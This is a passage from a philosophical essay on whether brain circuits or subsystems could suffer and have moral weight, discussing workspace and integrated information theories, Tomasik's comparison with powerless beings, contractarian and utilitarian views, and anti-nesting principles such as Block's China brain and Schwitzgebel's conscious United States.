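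Few components would meet this requirement if, as Fischer and colleagues suspect, functions such as selective attention and executive control combine information from much of the brain. Most local broadcasts then wouldn't matter, because their components lack such functions, not because they fail to influence the whole. A component that had these functions would be an exception.

### The search for ignition

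Researchers can at least test whether ignition happens when and where workspace theory predicts. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the largest test so far in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Their team, the Cogitate Consortium, had supporters of two rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

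Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself as a unified whole, and that no conscious system can contain another. Its supporters expect that network to lie mainly at the back of the brain, while workspace theorists give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

The 256 participants watched for a few targets among pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and measured the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All the pictures were easy to see, so a failed prediction would be hard to blame on a weak signal.

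Workspace theory's predictions held up fairly well for the moment a picture appeared. A computer using data from electrodes in the prefrontal cortex could identify whether a patient was looking at a face or an object with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This worked even when the patient had no need to pay attention to faces or objects. But accuracy was above 95% with data from the back of the brain, and adding the prefrontal data didn't improve it.

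The theory also predicted a second ignition when the picture vanished, because a blank screen is a new experience. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of one response at the start and another at the end. The analysis could detect that pattern, since it found ten electrodes in visual areas that showed it. The prefrontal electrodes also carried no detectable information about which way a face was turned, although the participants could plainly see it. A central prediction of integrated information theory also failed, because the areas at the back of the brain didn't stay synchronised for as long as the picture lasted.

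These results are a problem for the view that consciousness simply is broadcast through the prefrontal cortex. On that view, every change in what a person sees should come with a new broadcast. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only some contents, such as categories, and not finer details. But then people would see the direction of a face without the prefrontal cortex broadcasting it, the kind of experience Dennett thought made no sense. The results also count against higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies what we see.

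The study tested where the workspace is, not whether there is one, so defenders of workspace theory could place it in other regions and keep the rest of the theory. Dennett's account is even less vulnerable to the result, because it never depended on one location. The study also couldn't show whether a signal that fails to ignite goes unfelt, because the participants saw every picture. Testing that requires comparing pictures that people notice with pictures that they miss. Cogitate's other experiment does this with a video game in which faces appear in the background while the player collects falling objects, as the Templeton World Charity Foundation describes. But if a component of the player's mind experienced a face that the player missed, researchers would still record the face as missed.

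Nobody had settled the dispute by late 2026. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review that blames the measurements more than the theories, reports that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) describes a paper in *Neuron* by Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, two senior figures in the field, who conclude that such theories have not proved useful enough.

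Even a clear result about faces might not apply to pain, which matters far more to this question. Electrical stimulation of the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds, but it almost never hurts. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports that two neuroscientists take this as evidence that raw consciousness arises in the brainstem, far below the prefrontal cortex. If they are right, a signal might hurt without any broadcast through the cortex. A follower of Dennett could reply that the brainstem is influential too. Dennett himself cited a proposal by Parvizi and Damasio that circuits there evaluate signals by the body's needs and help decide which ones become famous. But if the pain is already present when those circuits evaluate a signal, it occurs before the signal becomes famous.

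## Does the comparison with powerless people and animals hold?

If a signal has to reach much of the brain before it hurts, neuroscientists may one day be able to tell us which circuits can suffer. Tomasik also objects to output-dependence on ethical grounds. Poor people have little say in what their governments do and animals have none, but few of us conclude that their suffering doesn't count. Tomasik asks why it would be right to ignore a component of a brain just because it doesn't control what the person says and remembers.

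We can set out his argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Lack of influence does not cancel the moral claims of poor people, animals, toddlers or adults who cannot speak.
2. Brain components that lack influence are like these people and animals in the ways that matter.
3. So lack of influence does not cancel the moral claims of those components.

The conclusion is only that if a component would otherwise have a moral claim, its lack of influence doesn't take that claim away. This doesn't imply that any component has such a claim.

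The people in Tomasik's examples lack influence in different ways. A poor woman can describe her troubles, but the people in power may not listen. A toddler can't, but usually gets help by screaming. A man who lost his speech in a stroke may still be rich and well connected. Tomasik adds the patients on midazolam, most of whom don't remember their pain. All of them matter, although each lacks speech, power or memory. But they can all cry out, flinch or pull away, which gives an onlooker much more evidence of suffering than a brain circuit does.

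### A death that nobody reports

In his dialogue for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik compares consciousness to the news. Stories compete for airtime, much as signals compete for the brain's global workspace, and the winners go out to everyone. The killing of a rich person in the United States gets far more attention than the killing of a poor person in Africa, because many more reporters cover it and readers, who correspond to neurons, are more likely to pass the story on. Tomasik compares covering up a scandal, or stopping reporters from writing about an atrocity, to giving a local anaesthetic. The damage continues, but news of it doesn't reach the rest of the system.

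Put this way, output-dependence sounds callous. Nobody thinks a massacre is less terrible because the army has cut the telephone lines. If the numbed foot is like a village that reporters can't reach, we should worry about the foot.

But another of Tomasik's examples in the same passage suggests the opposite. A sliver in your eye hurts much more than a sliver in your leg because the eye has many more nerve endings. The extra nerve endings seem to create some of the harm, since they make the injury more painful for you. Extra reporters only spread word of the American's death, without making it any worse for the American.

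A believer in workspace theory could say that this is the whole difference between a brain and a society. The village is a fair comparison only if something bad is already happening in the foot before the signal reaches the brain. In the village, we know that something bad is already happening, because people live there.

### Can powerlessness cancel a claim?

Hardly anyone would say that a beggar's lack of political influence makes his toothache morally unimportant. But some moral theories do give power a role, and someone who believes in output-dependence could borrow from them.

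The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, that the rules of justice, by which he meant mainly rules about property, exist only because they are useful. If everyone had more than enough, nobody would bother to own things, and after a shipwreck nobody blames the survivors for grabbing whatever might save them. Hume then imagined a species that lived among us and could reason, but was too weak ever to make us feel its resentment, however badly we treated it. He thought the rules of justice would not protect these creatures, because we would gain nothing by following them, and that the creatures would have possessions only as long as we allowed it. He thought animals really are in this position. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and links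 it to the idea that justice requires a rough equality of power.

Hume still thought that "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat these creatures gently. On his view, the weak have no property rights but their suffering counts, and Tomasik's argument needs just the claim about suffering. But this obligation is a weak protection, because Hume admitted that only compassion would restrain us, and people rarely feel compassion for a victim they can't detect.

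The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes a harsher theory, from David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier wanted to show that even people who care only about themselves have reason to be moral. He argued that everyone does better by cooperating, and that others will cooperate only with people who keep certain rules. It is therefore in each person's interest to keep the rules that self-interested bargainers would agree on. But bargainers gain nothing by including someone who has nothing to offer and cannot cause trouble. Critics including Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum object that such theories leave out people with severe disabilities, the world's poorest people and animals.

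Gauthier's theory is probably the best moral support for output-dependence. A component that has no effect on what a man says or does can neither help nor hinder him, so he has no reason to make an agreement with it. A headache, on the other hand, can force him to lie down. The philosopher John Rawls criticized this way of dividing things up as "to each according to his threat advantage".

Other philosophers have tried to make room for the powerless within theories of this kind. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, points out that the agreement is purely hypothetical, so being unable to speak or sign doesn't exclude anyone. A toddler's lack of speech would then be no obstacle, though having nothing to bargain with might be. Lawrence Becker suggests that self-interested people would want an insurance scheme that guaranteed decent care to anyone who became disabled. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes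 that healthy people might not agree to pay as much as people who are already disabled would. The scheme also can't help components of a mind, because people have no reason to insure themselves against becoming one of their own brain circuits.

Andrew Cohen's proposal could reach further. Suppose Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she accepts that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing of his own. If she agrees and then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. On similar grounds, Cohen (2016) argues in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* that contractarian theories can require decent treatment for many animals. Tomasik could likewise refuse to cooperate with anyone who disregarded brain components. But the components would then be safe only while people like Tomasik cared about them and had something to bargain with. Julia Tanner raises the same worry about animals.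 *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* defends theories based on mutual benefit, arguing that they can protect vulnerable people, but concedes that they can't guarantee this protection.

Gauthier's theory is about whom we benefit from bargaining with. I think this is a separate question from who has moral weight, because it has little to do with who can be hurt. A company could be a party to the agreement without feeling anything, while a dying child with nobody to speak for her might be left out. Anyone who uses the theory to dismiss brain components has to dismiss that child as well, and most people would rather give up the theory.

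Peter Singer starts from suffering instead of bargaining. Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to his *Animal Liberation* quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Singer's principle of equal consideration builds on this and holds that a being's suffering counts as much as similar suffering in any other, regardless of what kind of being it is, how much power it has or whether it can speak. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* explains why he thinks human equality already commits us to this principle. People differ in intelligence and in nearly everything else, so their equality can't rest on those traits. It can rest on the capacity to suffer, which animals have too.

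The argument from marginal cases reaches a similar result without relying on Singer's principle. Some people propose that humans matter and animals don't because humans have a certain ability, such as reasoning or keeping promises. Opponents reply that some humans, such as infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, lack that ability and plainly matter. Tomasik cites Dombrowski's *Babies and Beasts* (1997), a book-length study of the debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes how people with cognitive disabilities became test cases for such proposals.

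The same test applies to higher-level outputs. A newborn can't speak, does little or nothing deliberately and won't be able to recount anything that happens to her this week. Her pain matters, so none of those outputs is necessary for a whole human being's pain to matter.

McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, imagines a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires, intentions or hopes, and so no mental links to its own past or future. He thinks it would make no difference if the creature painlessly ceased to exist and an exact replica took its place. But he also thinks the creature's pain is bad and that we have a reason to stop it for the creature's own sake. Of the cases in this debate, this one is the closest to a brain component, assuming the component can feel.

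McMahan allows that a person's pain may count for more. In one of his illustrations, the creature's suffering has a badness of 100 and a person's has 90, but the person's higher status doubles the strength of the reason to help them, from 90 to 180. Singer, who says that "pain is pain", would reject the doubling. But they agree that the creature's pain has a weight above zero.

### Plato's city

Plato compared a mind to a society long before Tomasik did, and drew a different lesson. In Book IV of the *Republic*, Adeimantus complains that the rulers of Socrates' ideal city won't be very happy. Socrates replies that the aim is to make the whole city happy, not any one class. Someone painting a statue, he says, shouldn't give the eyes the most beautiful colour if that colour stops them looking like eyes.

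Socrates then looks for the same structure in a person and finds three parts: reason, spirit and appetite. A person is just when each part does its own job and reason rules. Reason is supposed to know what is good for each part as well as for the whole, so Plato didn't think it should ignore the others. But on his account, an appetite is not wronged when this arrangement leaves it unsatisfied.

Many modern readers dislike Plato's politics because a citizen has a life of her own, which can go badly while the city flourishes. Few of them mind when a man on a diet overrules his appetite for cake, because they assume that an appetite, unlike a citizen, is not a subject. Comparing a mind with a society can therefore support either Plato's conclusion or Tomasik's, depending on what we already believe about the parts.

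### Does the comparison assume what it must show?

Everyone agrees that a poor woman is a subject who can suffer, and we know this without asking how much influence she has. People disagree about whether a brain component can suffer, so comparing it with her seems to assume that it can.

The philosophers' examples have the same limitation. Hume described his weak creatures as rational and capable of resentment, and *Hume on Resentment* stresses that they can resent their inferior position even though they have no share in the conventions that create rights. McMahan stipulates that his creature feels pain. Singer says that if a being can't suffer or enjoy anything, there is nothing to take into account. We can use his principle to decide how to treat a sufferer only after we have identified one by other means.

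Whether this makes Tomasik's argument circular depends on what his opponent believes. An opponent might grant that a circuit is in pain but say the pain doesn't matter because the circuit has no effect on what the person says or does. This is the strict form of output-dependence, and the comparison is a good reply to it, because the opponent must then explain why the circuit's pain doesn't matter when a powerless beggar's does. If the opponent instead says the circuit feels nothing because its signals never reach the rest of the brain, the comparison doesn't show that this is wrong.

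Tomasik seems to have had the first opponent in mind. He brings in poor people and animals only after arguing that subsystems may be conscious "to themselves", as a reply to someone who would still dismiss them. To people who think global broadcast is what matters, he instead asks why a broadcast should have to be global. So the charge of circularity is a little unfair to him. His comparison works against strict output-dependence, but that view has few if any defenders. Most people who dismiss a brain circuit do so because they think it feels nothing.

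Political influence also differs from influence within a brain. A man who loses his vote still feels his toothache as much as before, but the ache goes if a dentist numbs the nerve. Political influence is no part of feeling pain, whereas on theories such as Dennett's "fame in the brain", a feeling consists of influence over other processes. On those theories, a pain with no influence is a contradiction, like a famous person nobody has heard of, so the question of why we should ignore such a pain doesn't arise.

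Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who defends animals but dislikes the argument from marginal cases, raises a further difficulty. *Marginal cases on trial* quotes her objection that the argument treats a living thing as "a heap of properties rather than a functional unity". A human without reason isn't just a dog with a human shape, because the rest of a human being develops to work together with reason.

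Korsgaard's objection seems even stronger for circuits than for toddlers. A toddler who can't talk is still a complete organism that sees a biscuit, wants it and crawls towards it. A brain circuit is a different sort of thing, not a toddler with fewer abilities, and most of what it does makes sense only as a contribution to something larger. But her objection doesn't prove that a part can never also be a functional unity. A large circuit that monitored its own state and worked to keep it within limits would at least be a candidate.

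### What would count as evidence?

People believe that dogs feel pain because of how dogs behave and how their bodies work, not because dogs are powerless. Tomasik quotes Zimmermann's (1986) definition of pain as an unpleasant sensory experience, caused by actual or potential injury, that leads to protective reactions and learned avoidance and may alter social behaviour. A dog that steps on a tack in a corner of the garage yelps, lifts its paw, avoids that corner afterwards and may snap at other dogs for the rest of the day.

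A circuit can't lift a paw, so we would have to look for a similar response inside the brain. Tomasik cites the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who suggests that a part of an animal might be conscious of something that makes it change its *internal* behaviour, while the whole animal is unaware of it. Zimmermann's signs might then translate roughly as follows.

| Sign of pain in a dog | Possible equivalent in a brain component |
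|---|---|
| It lifts and licks the injured paw | It changes its own activity in ways that reduce the damage signal |
| Its heart beats faster | Its general state shifts, so that it responds differently to everything |
| It avoids the place where it got hurt | It learns which inputs precede the damage signal and works to prevent them |
| It snaps at other dogs | It changes how it exchanges signals with neighbouring components |

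Neuroscientists could look for all of these without asking anyone how they feel, but very simple systems can pass such tests. Tomasik says that even basic learning programs fit the parts of Zimmermann's definition about avoidance and changed behaviour. He gives a similar example about the mirror test, in which an animal shows self-awareness by touching a mark on its face that it can see only in a mirror. An engineer could build a robot to detect and touch a dye spot on its face, and it would pass without being self-aware in any interesting sense.

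His remedy is to use many tests and to give more credit to systems that pass them in roughly the way brains do. A component that showed all four signs would be a much better candidate than one that showed only the first. But the signs would still be weaker evidence than they are in a dog, because no component has ever told anyone what, if anything, it feels when its internal states change. I limp when my foot hurts, other people who limp tell me that theirs hurt too, and dogs are built enough like us that the same explanation probably applies to them.

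Physiology is harder to interpret. In one way, a component of a human brain resembles us more than any animal does, because it consists of human neurons. But we think dogs feel pain partly because their brains contain the kinds of structure that are active in us when we say we hurt, whereas an isolated circuit, as described, is a kind that can be active in us when we say we feel nothing. Those reports are strong evidence against hidden pain if they cover everything that goes on in a brain, but they are no evidence about the circuit if they cover only what the speaking subject feels.

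### Who is doing the judging?

Tomasik thinks people's reports about their own minds can't cover everything, because a subsystem may have too little influence on speech to show up in them. When a woman says "there's only one of us in here", the circuits that control her speech produce the sentence. A circuit that can't influence them couldn't have changed what she said, so her statement doesn't show that there is only one.

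This is a good reply, but it only undercuts evidence against hidden suffering, without giving evidence for it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that some circuit in her brain suffers without her knowing. She attends closely to her own mind for an hour, finds no other sufferer and lowers her estimate to 1 in 1,000. This is a mistake because she would have found nothing whether or not the circuit was suffering. She should go back to 1 in 100, but the reply gives her no reason to go higher.

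A defender of the comparison can also point out that people once disputed whether animals were subjects. In the seventeenth century, followers of Descartes described animals as machines, but hardly anyone now says that about dogs. Reducing Suffering places this change in what Singer calls the expanding circle, the gradual spread of moral concern from family and tribe to other people and then to animals. The defender can argue that we may be making a similar mistake if we deny that circuits are subjects.

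We may be repeating an old mistake, but the history doesn't all point one way. People have also believed that rivers, winds and planets had minds, and most of them later changed their views. A list of only the beings that gained moral concern omits these cases. The case for animals became stronger as people learned more about their bodies and behaviour, and the earlier doubts were not evidence for it. The Cartesians also had to explain away a dog's yelps, while a circuit shows no comparable behaviour.

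A better historical reply to the objection that we already know poor people are subjects is that powerful people have often belittled the minds of those they ruled, as well as their interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Mills and Carole Pateman argue that white people and men have upheld unspoken contracts to dominate others, and that these contracts require the dominant group to see itself as intellectually superior. So power can distort our judgement about who has a mind worth considering, which is the judgement we have to make about components. The difference is that the people those rulers dominated could speak, argue and resist, and the rulers ignored this obvious evidence.

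### A warning about bias

The comparison works better as a warning than as a proof. As a warning, it requires only that we, when we judge components, are like the people who misjudged the poor, even if components are not like poor people.

Hume described one such misjudgement. He wrote that Europeans' sense of superiority tempted them to imagine they stood to the Indians as humans stand to animals, and that they then threw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. Hume shared some of the prejudice, since he called the Indians "barbarous", but he saw what it led Europeans to do. The strong were supposed to protect the weak by treating them gently, but they stopped as soon as it was convenient.

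Convenience can affect our views of small minds too. In an essay on brain size, Reducing Suffering says that people have a vested interest in disregarding small brains, because having to worry about them would make life much harder. The essay quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who finds it hard to accept that we would have to work very hard to avoid harming insects, even if they turned out to be sentient. A duty to look after the circuits in our own heads could be even more burdensome. Planters got rich from slavery, though, and nobody gets rich by ignoring a circuit, so the motive to disregard circuits is probably weaker.

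Ignorance may be the bigger problem. People care more about what they can see. Reducing Suffering mentions drone operators who called civilian deaths "bug splats" because the victims looked small on the screen. A circuit inside a skull is harder to see than a civilian or an insect. Reducing Suffering also quotes Singer's remark that it is easy to criticise our grandfathers' prejudices and much harder to search for prejudices among our own beliefs.

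Bias can also make us sympathize too readily. Tomasik observes that children grow attached to dolls and adults feel for cartoon characters, while a computation with no face gets no sympathy whatever it does. Calling a circuit "poor" or "voiceless" encourages us to picture it as a person. Reducing Suffering concedes that picturing molecules as little creatures is illegitimate, because it attributes to them mental machinery they don't have. Picturing a circuit as a beggar is illegitimate for the same reason. A general warning against narrow sympathies also can't tell us how far to extend our concern, since the same essay uses that warning on behalf of atoms.

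The warning is most useful for testing particular reasons for dismissing a component. We can ask whether we would accept the same reason for dismissing a newborn baby or a hen. "It can't tell anyone", "it won't remember" and "it can't fight back" all fail this test, and "it's only small" looks doubtful. "Nothing in it evaluates the damage, learns from it or tries to make it stop" passes, because babies and hens have parts that do these things. But we can't test "its signals never reach the rest of the brain" this way. When a baby or a hen is hurt, the signals normally do reach the rest of its brain, so neither can show us whether pain could exist if they didn't.

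## Can a conscious whole have conscious parts?

Nearly everyone who sees a hen in pain thinks that only the hen is suffering. Someone could use that thought to argue that no circuit in her brain matters morally in its own right, even one that controls what she does, because each circuit is part of a conscious animal and no part of a conscious animal is itself conscious. This argument relies on an *anti-nesting principle*, a rule that a conscious system cannot have conscious systems as parts, or cannot be part of another conscious system. If such a rule excludes the circuits, they cannot be hurt, and we don't need to ask how much influence they have.

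Many people believe that individual humans are conscious, but that groups of humans and parts of humans are not. As Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015), they can defend this by finding a structural feature that consciousness needs and only individuals have. If they can't find one, they need a rule against nesting, which says that one conscious thing can't be part of another.

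### Putnam's bees and Block's tiny people

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. On his account, an organism can feel pain if it has the right organisation, which includes something like preferences, an ability to learn and sensors that normally signal damage to its body. A swarm of bees might fit that description as well as a single bee does. Putnam added the condition that nothing that can feel pain divides into parts that each have the right organisation. The only reason he gave was to stop swarms of bees from counting as single pain feelers.

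Under this rule, the bees can feel pain but the swarm can't, so the rule gives no reason to ignore a part. If a woman's brain divided completely into circuits that could each feel pain, the rule would imply that she couldn't. Since she can, a believer in the rule would have to conclude that her brain doesn't divide that way. It would be remarkable if she could learn this about her brain just by feeling pain.

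Ned Block called Putnam's condition ad hoc, and his *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) showed how hard it is to word. If the condition rules out pain only in wholes that divide entirely into feeling parts, it still allows pain in a brain with one suffering circuit among many unfeeling ones. If it rules out pain in any whole with a feeling part, then a woman pregnant with a sentient fetus can't feel pain, and neither can a man with a sentient parasite.

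Block tried to repair the rule by banning feeling parts only if they play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation. He then imagined a region of space where matter is infinitely divisible and intelligent people are smaller than our electrons. They discover our kind of matter and decide to imitate it. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and fly them so that masses of ships behave like oxygen and carbon. You arrive knowing nothing about this and set up a colony. You breathe the "oxygen" and eat plants that grow from the "carbon". Your body constantly replaces its molecules, so within a few years you consist mostly of inhabited ships.

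Block thought you would feel pain as much as ever, because the chemistry at the junctions between your nerve cells would work as before. If he is right, even the repaired rule is false. The case also shows how a feeling person could contain a hidden sufferer. A pilot in your knee could be miserable for years without your noticing, and her misery would still matter.

### A nation that runs one mind

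Block's best-known case works in the other direction, from people up to a larger mind. In it, the government of China gives each of its billion citizens a two-way radio and a simple job. If a certain signal arrives while a certain letter is showing on a satellite display, the citizen sends another signal and changes the letter. The radios connect the citizens to each other and to an artificial body. For an hour, the nation has the same functional organisation as your mind, so the body responds to everything as you would.

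Block doubted that the nation would feel anything, and he used the example to argue against functionalism, which seems to imply that the nation would have your experiences. Others accept that implication. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, counts both the collective mind and the citizens, because the citizens stay conscious when they pick up their radios.

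The citizens are a problem for output-dependence. Each job covers one combination of letter and signal, so many citizens will have nothing to do for the whole hour. Suppose one of these idle citizens has a broken wrist. She has no effect on what the artificial body says or does, but nobody would conclude that her wrist doesn't matter during that hour. A defender of output-dependence can reply that she is a whole person with outputs of her own, such as groaning, and that the view applies only to parts. But she is also part of the nation, so the defender has to say which systems count as wholes, and why a brain circuit that sends signals to its neighbours isn't one.

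### Is the United States conscious?

Schwitzgebel (2014) thinks we may not need to imagine a nation like this. His paper, *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses materialists, who believe that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens with very different bodies could be.

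Two of his invented species are meant to broaden our ideas about what such a body could look like. A supersquid's brain is spread over a thousand tentacles, which exchange signals by light and keep working together when they detach and swim away. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. An anthead can enjoy Shakespeare, although none of its insects has heard of him. If both species are conscious, a mind's parts can be physically separate, and they can be animals.

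Schwitzgebel then asks what makes a brain special, if shape and material don't. Materialists usually mention complex information processing and flexible, goal-directed responses to the world. The United States has both. Its army goes around mountains instead of into them, its census counts its members, and its astronomers watch for asteroids. He also compares the amount of communication. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or about 10¹⁴ in total. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells per eye. If 1/300 of what those cells receive counts as communication from other people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections.

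The conclusion depends on materialism, so a reader who finds it absurd can treat it as an argument against materialism. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a materialist could instead avoid the conclusion because the country's abilities may come mostly from those of individual Americans, and only slightly from how they are connected. Schwitzgebel replied that, according to workspace theory, something similar is true of people, since specialised networks do most of the brain's work.

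François Kammerer's *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious* (2015) turned Chalmers's idea into a more careful anti-nesting principle. Roughly, a whole is not conscious if it behaves like a conscious being only because some of its parts have conscious thoughts about it. By this principle, the United States is not conscious, because it could not fight a war or hold a census if no American had any idea of the country. The principle does not rule out conscious antheads, because their insects know nothing about the mammoth. You would also still be conscious if tiny organisms took over the work of your neurons, because unthinking neurons can do the same work.

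Kammerer's reason is a form of Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more than an explanation needs. When a puppet waves, the puppeteer's intentions explain the wave, so we don't need to suppose that the puppet wants anything. Similarly, we can explain what America does by the thoughts of Americans, without supposing that America itself has any.

In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) thinks this argument proves too much. He points out that cells could in principle explain everything a person does, and particles could explain how a baseball breaks a window, but we still believe in people and baseballs. The higher-level explanation may even be simpler. For example, saying that an army landed at one beach because that beach had the clearest road to the capital is much shorter than describing the motives of every private.

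He also describes Leo, who handles the video from one stretch of an ocean trench for a conscious group. Leo learns that the group exists but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and continues only because he feels he owes it to the group. His thought about the group is now necessary for his work, so on one reading of Kammerer's rule the group stops seeing that part of the trench, although it receives the same video and describes it in the same words. When Leo cheers up on Thursday, the group sees that part again. Kammerer could avoid this by defining "necessary" more strictly, but almost any job can be broken into steps that need no conscious thought, so a very strict version of the rule would exclude almost nothing.

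The dispute matters less for brain circuits than it seems. Kammerer's rule denies consciousness only to wholes. If a circuit in a woman's brain could suffer without having any idea of her, his rule would allow both the circuit and the woman to be conscious.

### The exclusion rule

Integrated information theory has a rule that can exclude parts of a system from being conscious. The theory gives each set of connected units a number, φ, for how far the set works as a single thing. To calculate φ, researchers find the cut through the set that makes the least difference, then measure how much of the set's causal power over itself that cut destroys. Many overlapping sets can have a φ above zero. Under the exclusion rule, the one with the highest φ, called a complex, is conscious, and no set that overlaps it is.

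*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three units, a, B and C. Unit a alone has a φ of 0.06, a and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. The pair has the highest φ, so neither a alone nor all three together is a subject. The search then continues among the remaining units, and C could still be a complex of its own. According to *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), any system divides completely into complexes that don't overlap, some huge and others negligibly small.

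Supporters give several reasons for the rule. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, first argue from what experience is like. When you look at your room, you don't also have a separate experience of it without its colours, or of only its right half. They also argue that if one neuron belonged to several subjects at once, we would be counting its effects several times. Albantakis and colleagues add the principle that what exists is whatever exists the most.

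The point about experience is the weakest. You can tell that *you* don't have a second experience of half the room, but if a part of your brain had one, you wouldn't notice it. The point about double counting is better, though Schwitzgebel doubts that Occam's razor works well for parts and wholes. A hydrogen atom consists of a proton and an electron, and believing in all three doesn't obviously count anything twice. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) also notes that complexes could overlap in earlier versions of the theory, before the rule was added, so a person could accept that consciousness is integrated information and still believe in conscious parts.

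In his main objection, Schwitzgebel imagines a national election with so many voters and ballot measures, organised in the right way, that the country integrates more information than any voter's brain. Under the exclusion rule, all the voters would lose consciousness, though they would carry on chatting and filling in forms. Because the country either integrates more information than a voter's brain or doesn't, there would be an exact point at which one more postal vote made them unconscious. Tononi and Koch deny that groups of people are conscious, so they would presumably say that no real election comes close. That makes the case less alarming, but the theory still implies that a large enough election would have this effect.

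The result is just as strange when two overlapping systems tie for the highest φ. According to *System Integrated Information* (2022), each excludes the other and the search continues without them. So if a circuit in a man's brain became exactly as integrated as the larger network around it, neither would be conscious.

In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) raise a difficulty for any rule that needs an exact number of minds. They imagine 200 robots on a planet and a computer in orbit above them. With thin connections there are 201 minds, and with fast enough connections there is one. In between, a robot might have a plan of strength 3.4 to pick one flower while the computer has a plan of strength 2.6 for it to pick another, and the stronger plan wins wherever it came from. They think a system like this may have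 no definite number of minds. Someone who accepts the exclusion rule can answer that φ determines the exact number, but then a tiny change in the wiring that hardly affects what the robots do could turn 201 subjects into one.

### The argument from inner sameness

Suppose engineers keep a mouse's brain alive in a tank, while a computer sends it the signals a body would normally send. The computer sends the signals of a crushed paw, and the mouse is in pain. The engineers then make the brain part of a much larger network, which reads the activity of the brain's cells and sends them exactly the same signals as the computer did. Every cell in the brain keeps doing what it would have done anyway, so it is hard to see how joining the network could end the pain.

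According to the argument from inner sameness, the mouse's brain is the same inside before and after the engineers connect it, so if it was conscious before, it is conscious afterwards. Brian Cutter relies on a principle of this kind in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*. He calls it Intrinsicality: if two things are exactly alike on the inside, either both are conscious or neither is.

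The argument also directly challenges output-dependence. Suppose the network records the mouse's activity but never uses it, so the mouse has no effect on what the network does. Output-dependence would then imply that the mouse's pain mattered fully before the engineers connected it to the network, not at all while it was connected, and fully again once they disconnected it. It would also imply that a vet could help the mouse as much by connecting it to such a network as by giving it morphine.

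It doesn't follow that every brain circuit is conscious. A circuit in a working brain constantly receives signals from its neighbours and changes in response, so cutting it out would usually change its inner workings. The argument applies only if we compare the circuit with an isolated copy that receives the same signals artificially and we already have reason to think the copy would feel something.

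Opponents can reply that a thing's consciousness depends partly on what is outside it. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, for example, think an experience of red depends on past connections between the brain and red objects. This doesn't help opponents here, because the mouse's brain has the same past whether or not it is part of the network. Cutter also adjusts his principle to compare only duplicates that share the relevant history. Dennett's theory doesn't help much either, because the damage signal still has its usual influence throughout the mouse's own brain.

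The reply needs a rule about being part of something larger, such as the exclusion rule, which fits awkwardly with the rest of integrated information theory. Tononi and Koch call consciousness an intrinsic property and compare it to mass. They also predict that if communication between the two halves of a person's brain gradually decreased, a minimal further reduction would at some point suddenly turn one mind into two. The left half would then become a subject, although almost nothing inside it had changed. Cutter mentions a suggestion by Mørch that would reduce this tension, which is that having the highest φ may only cause experience, and the experience itself may be a further, inner property.

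Theodore Sider offers a simpler version of the reply. If you removed a window from a house, the rest would still be a house, but while the window is in place, the rest isn't a second house. "House" applies only to the largest thing of the right kind. Sider thinks "conscious" works the same way. On his view, a brain may have every inner feature that a conscious being needs, but it doesn't count as conscious if it is part of a larger thing that also has those features.

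Cutter calls this a "wretched subterfuge". Houses have no welfare, so it makes no difference to them what we call them. But if something is, on the inside, exactly like a person in agony, withholding the word "agony" doesn't make it any better off. This is a good answer to Sider, who accepts that the part has the inner feature and withholds only the name. It is less effective against a supporter of the exclusion rule, who thinks the part really feels nothing, though that supporter has to accept that plugging in a cable can completely cure pain.

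### Would a circuit be conscious on its own?

Fischer and colleagues set out an argument that combines inner sameness with a claim about the brain:

1. Some brain subsystems would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. If a subsystem would be conscious in isolation, it is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system.
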